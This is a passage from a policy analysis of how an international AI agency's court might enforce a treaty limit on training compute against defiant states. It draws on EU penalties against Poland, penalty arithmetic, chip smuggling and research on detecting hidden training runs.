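In this section's hypothetical case, an AI agency's members have agreed not to use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train any model, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. One member's government then licenses a company to train a much larger model on 100,000 leading AI chips for 90 days. The agency objects, its court orders a halt, and the government refuses.

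The figures are round but realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. One of its researchers, commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, said recent large runs have lasted up to 90 days. If the chips cost 3.1 billion dollars and last four years, as in the earlier example of a wrongly halted run, using them for 90 days is worth about 190 million dollars.

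### Notice, evidence and the order to stop

When a government issues a licence openly, the licence is most of the evidence. If the agency objects on the first day, the deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the government about a week to explain itself and admit inspectors, so a judge on duty could order a halt on the eighth day.

An order on the eighth day would be fast for a court but too late to keep the run under this limit. A leading chip does roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the run reaches half that speed on each chip, it passes the limit of 10^24 operations after about six hours. By the eighth day it has used some 35 times the limit, and by the end almost 400 times. The court can therefore enforce the limit only if it hears the case before the run begins. The treaty could require governments to report such a licence 30 days before the run starts, so that the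 judge could suspend it while the chips were still idle. An order on the eighth day would still be useful, because it would stop the model at less than a tenth of its planned training.

Training is harder to prove if the government says that the chips are doing something else. Data on a data centre's electricity use could justify an inspection but would hardly justify a halt. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for training in this data, five minutes at a time. One version of the test would never flag 25 of the training runs in the study, however long it monitored them. After a day of monitoring, a simpler rule raised two false alarms in 2,000 cases without training, but it flagged fewer real runs. If an agency applied that rule to 1,000 data centres every day, it would wrongly suspect about one a day, while the draft by Scher and colleagues allows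 at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could probably check compliance with rules on data-centre training within a few years if they tried seriously. They would need to install special hardware and build a jointly checked data centre that can run computations without exposing them.

### Poland's 209 days

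The EU's Court of Justice imposed a daily penalty on Poland 209 days after the Commission sued over its muzzle law. In the Turów mine case, the penalty came 206 days after the lawsuit, although CEJE (2021), a legal research centre in Geneva, reports that the judge found it "unequivocally clear" that Poland had not complied. Turów is the closer match for a training run because coal mining cannot be undone.

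The table assumes that the training run starts on the day of the lawsuit.

| Event | Day | 90-day run | Run of 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical court orders a halt | 8 | 9% done | 3% done |
| Muzzle law: interim order | 104 | Finished | 40% done |
| Muzzle law: daily penalty | 209 | Finished | 80% done |
| Muzzle law: final judgment | 795 | Finished | Finished |

If the case followed the Polish timetable, the interim order would arrive two weeks after a 90-day training run had ended. A run as long as Epoch AI's central estimate of the practical maximum would be subject to the penalty only for its last fifth.

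AI also changes during those 209 days. Globaia charts data from METR, a group that tests AI systems, on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. As of April 2026 that length was doubling every 129 days, so it would triple in 209. Task length does not measure danger, but a judge would be ruling on a licence issued when AI could complete tasks only a third as long.

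Better training methods matter more for the limit itself. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. After 209 days, a developer would need roughly half as much. After the 795 days that the muzzle law judgment took, it would need about an eleventh, so a run ten times over the limit could be repeated within it. Scher and colleagues want to ban the research behind this trend, which would slow the trend if the ban held. Without such a ban, the court could condemn a model that anyone might by then lawfully train.

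### The sum that would deter

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest 720 to 740 billion dollars in 2026, or about 2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Poland's daily penalty of a million euros in less than a minute, and the whole muzzle law penalty of 556.5 million euros in about eight hours.

The comparison shows the scale of the industry but exaggerates the stakes in one case, because most of that money pays for lawful work. The deterrence condition, which compares the benefit of defiance with the penalty a state expects to pay, is a better measure. In the hypothetical case, 82 days of training remain after the order.

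At a million euros a day, the state would owe about 95 million dollars for those days (assuming 1.15 dollars to the euro). The chips' time over the same period is worth about 175 million dollars. The penalty would add roughly half to the cost of the hardware, which would stop only a project that was barely worth doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that verification and enforcement raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A hundredfold increase over the 190 million dollars of chip time would come to about 19 billion dollars.

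The table gives the daily penalty needed for three values that a government might place on finishing the model, assuming no other costs. The value in the last row is 1% of the annual output of the United States.

| Value of finishing the run | Collection certain | One chance in two | One chance in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion dollars | 12 million | 24 million | 122 million |
| 19 billion dollars | 232 million | 463 million | 2.3 billion |
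| 300 billion dollars | 3.7 billion | 7.3 billion | 37 billion |

Even the smallest of these sums is about ten times Poland's penalty, and the largest are more than any government would agree to risk when it joined. A lower penalty could work if it continued after the run ended, until the state gave up the model. A penalty as heavy as Hungary's, almost 0.2% of annual output each year, would take about five years to reach 1% of annual output. For it to work, a government would have to believe on the eighth day that the agency would still be collecting in the fifth year.

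The value in the first column depends on what the government believes. If its ministers thought the model might escape their control, they would value finishing it much less, and a modest penalty might be enough. But a government that feared the most powerful models could still want one slightly stronger than its rivals have, so shared fear would reduce the penalty needed but not eliminate it.

### A small state that depends on the agency

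Suppose a small state has an annual output of 50 billion dollars, and a foreign company pays it 150 million to host the run. The agency gives the state shared chips and model access worth 300 million a year and holds its deposit of 25 million. The court orders the state to halt the run and says the state will lose its benefits and deposit if it refuses.

If the suspension lasts only as long as the run, the state loses 67 million in benefits and the 25 million deposit, but still comes out 58 million ahead by refusing. The suspension has to last about 152 days, well beyond the end of the run, before refusal costs more than it earns. With a minimum suspension of one year, the state would lose 325 million and would probably comply. Leaving would not avoid the loss, because it would end the same benefits permanently.

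However, the company could raise its offer. Another 175 million dollars, less than 6% of the price of the chips, would cover the state's loss. The court would therefore have to fine the company as well, and other members' courts could collect the fine if the company had property or customers in their countries.

### A rich state with its own chips and companies

A state with 30 trillion dollars of output would have a deposit of about 15 billion. If the state valued the model at 300 billion, the agency could collect only a twentieth of that without the state's cooperation. A country that makes its own chips would also have little need for the agency's other benefits.

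Trade limits would have to make up the difference. If they cost the state 0.5% of its output, or 150 billion dollars a year, the other members would need to keep them in place for almost two years, while paying higher prices themselves. The state would have its model after 90 days, and it might reasonably bet that some members would lift their limits before the two years were up.

The member would not need to leave to finish the run. If it gave notice on the eighth day, a four-month notice period would end more than a month after the run did. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing state hand over or disable its chips, but no court could enforce that clause against a great power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

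The best chance of getting the state to comply is through its own courts. If parliament has written the limit into national law, a competitor that has kept to it could ask a domestic court to annul the licence, using the international ruling as evidence of what the limit means. If the court did so, the government would have to defy its own courts as well to keep refusing. This route depends on the statute, as the case of the Mexican prisoners in the United States showed.

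### A state whose government controls the courts

The third member has an economy of about a trillion dollars, roughly the size of Poland's. Its government values a national model at 5 billion dollars, ten times its deposit of 500 million. The day after the order to halt, its constitutional court declares that the agency has exceeded its powers. Prosecutors charge an engineer who sent documents to the inspectors, and judges chosen by the government hear her case. If the agency fines the company, no local court will enforce the fine.

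The government still depends on others for chips, so members could refuse to sell it more. That would not stop a run that uses chips it already has, and smuggling can get around a ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled leading chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. Even the lowest figure would be enough for almost three runs of this size.

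An election might bring in a government that wants to comply. In Poland that happened about 25 months after the million-euro order, enough time for eight 90-day runs in a row. The agency would have more success in other member states, where independent judges could seize the company's property and the engineer could find protection. Members could also agree in advance to disregard rulings from a constitutional court that failed the test of independence, as the Court of Justice in effect did with Poland's Tribunal. This would settle the law outside the country but would not stop the run.

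### What the court could not undo

A law stops operating when parliament repeals it. Poland reversed the early retirement of its Supreme Court judges this way, though the captured Council's nominees remain. A trained model, however, is a file, and one with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Deleting the model file would not remove what others had learned from it. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to create its R1 model. The engineers would also remember which methods had worked, and could repeat the training run more cheaply.

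A penalty that lasted until the state gave up the model would have no clear end, because inspectors can confirm that a copy has been destroyed but can't prove that no other exists. At some point the court would have to accept the government's word or keep charging the penalty forever. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, an agency would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

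Copying a model takes little hardware, but serving millions of users takes large data centres, which inspectors can monitor. An order to stop using a finished model could therefore limit the state's gain even after an order to stop training had failed. It would do little to prevent misuse that needs only a few machines.

The other difference is that a government can hide a training run, whereas Poland published its laws. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million AI chips produced, 15.7 million of which can be traced to the company that owns them. It expects that much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It considers a site with 100,000 chips difficult but not impossible to hide. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a run spread over many small sites.

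Both assessments depend on how many chips a training run needs. If methods improve threefold a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, and smaller sites are easier to hide. A court can't order a halt to a run nobody has found, so it would become less useful as sites got smaller.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks. It adds that data centres are visible, so an agreement could require their owners to produce logs of how they used them. An AI agreement could likewise cover only what inspectors can see. That would make the court's rulings more dependable and leave hidden sites to intelligence services.

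### What the court could still achieve

Some disputes would be sincere. For example, a government might believe that the limit does not cover computation used to generate the model's training data. Engineers from both sides could often settle this without a judge. But in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency's own staff write the counting rules, so they would be ruling on their own work. A minister can also accept losing before a neutral judge more easily than conceding to a rival. Most EU infringement cases end before the Commission sues, partly because a court is available if the talks fail.

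A court could establish what had happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may be unwilling to limit themselves if they can't trust others to do the same. A finding that an accused state had kept to the limit could therefore be worth as much as a finding of breach. Most members have no satellites or spies and would need such findings, though the great powers would trust their own intelligence over any panel. Several governments relied on the aviation council's finding to establish the facts about Flight MH17, although Russia did not change its position.

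Members that jointly restrict trade with a government that defies the court may break their own trade commitments. The treaty could permit named measures once the court had ruled, which would protect members from one another's complaints. Powerful states would act without a ruling if they felt threatened, and Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can prevent this. The greater danger is that a government would treat the ruling as permission for an air strike, which the treaty could make less likely by leaving force off the list of permitted measures. Smaller economies gain most from the legal protection, and many of them would have to join the restrictions before access to their combined market was worth more to the defiant government than its AI model.

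In Poland, judges applied the Court's rulings at the cost of their own salaries, and groups such as Wolne Sądy used the penalty order against the government. An AI project would probably attract less opposition, because it would be secret or a source of national pride. A government could also present the order as foreign interference, as Hungary's did with its penalty. But the project would need the cooperation of a small group of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical. A ruling that the work was unlawful would give some of them a reason to refuse, and other members a reason to offer them asylum. If a few dozen left, that might slow the training run more than a penalty would.

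Poland never paid its penalties voluntarily, but according to Fitzgerald, Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid a European Commission fine in the third quarter of 2026. Although a company could treat a fine as a cost of doing business, AI companies need outside money in a way that a military laboratory does not. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, five of them spent 31.8 billion dollars more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. Lenders would scrutinize a project that a court had declared unlawful and whose product the company might be unable to sell abroad. This argument fails if the government takes over the project.

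A penalty that the agency can't collect today is still owed, and a later government may want to be rid of it, as Hungary's now does. Critics could object that the debt would fall on ministers who opposed the breach and on voters who removed the government responsible, and that the new government would keep the model anyway. The treaty could partly address this by letting the court reduce the debt in exchange for specific steps, such as opening the site, moving the weights into sealed storage and publishing the records. EU law rules out such retroactive reductions, but an AI treaty could allow them. Other members would then get information about the project, which is more useful to them than the money.

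### Whether a defied court would weaken the agreement

All of this assumes that the court survives, unlike southern Africa's tribunal and the World Trade Organization's appeals body. An AI agreement would be more fragile than the treaties that created those two bodies, because its members would hold back only as long as their rivals did. If the court publicly ruled that one member had exceeded the limit by a factor of 400 and nothing happened, the others could decide that their own restraint was pointless. Several more training runs over the limit might follow.

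In an open breach the rivals would know about the licence anyway. Without a court, each of them would judge the seriousness of the breach alone, probably assuming the worst. A ruling at least gives them a single account of what the state has done and what it must do to end the matter. The EU's experience is also somewhat reassuring, since Poland's defiance peaked in 2021 and 2022, and three years later the Commission was still settling nearly all its cases with member states before suing. This is weak evidence for an AI agency, though, because EU members benefit from the single market whatever Poland does.

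The court could avoid orders it can't enforce by making only findings of fact when the defendant is a great power and issuing binding orders only to other members. That would keep its record of compliance high, but smaller members would notice that binding orders applied only to them, and the draft by Scher and colleagues already gives the two largest powers control of the Council.

How other members respond matters more than the court's prestige. At the World Trade Organization, the winner can retaliate with tariffs, which hurt the offender and end when it complies. If a rival responds to an unlawful training run with one of its own, the offender loses nothing it already had, and there are two dangerous models. Members would need to agree on a different response, such as trade limits, before the first breach, because a government that sees a competitor 35 times over the limit on the eighth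 day will not wait long for a negotiation.
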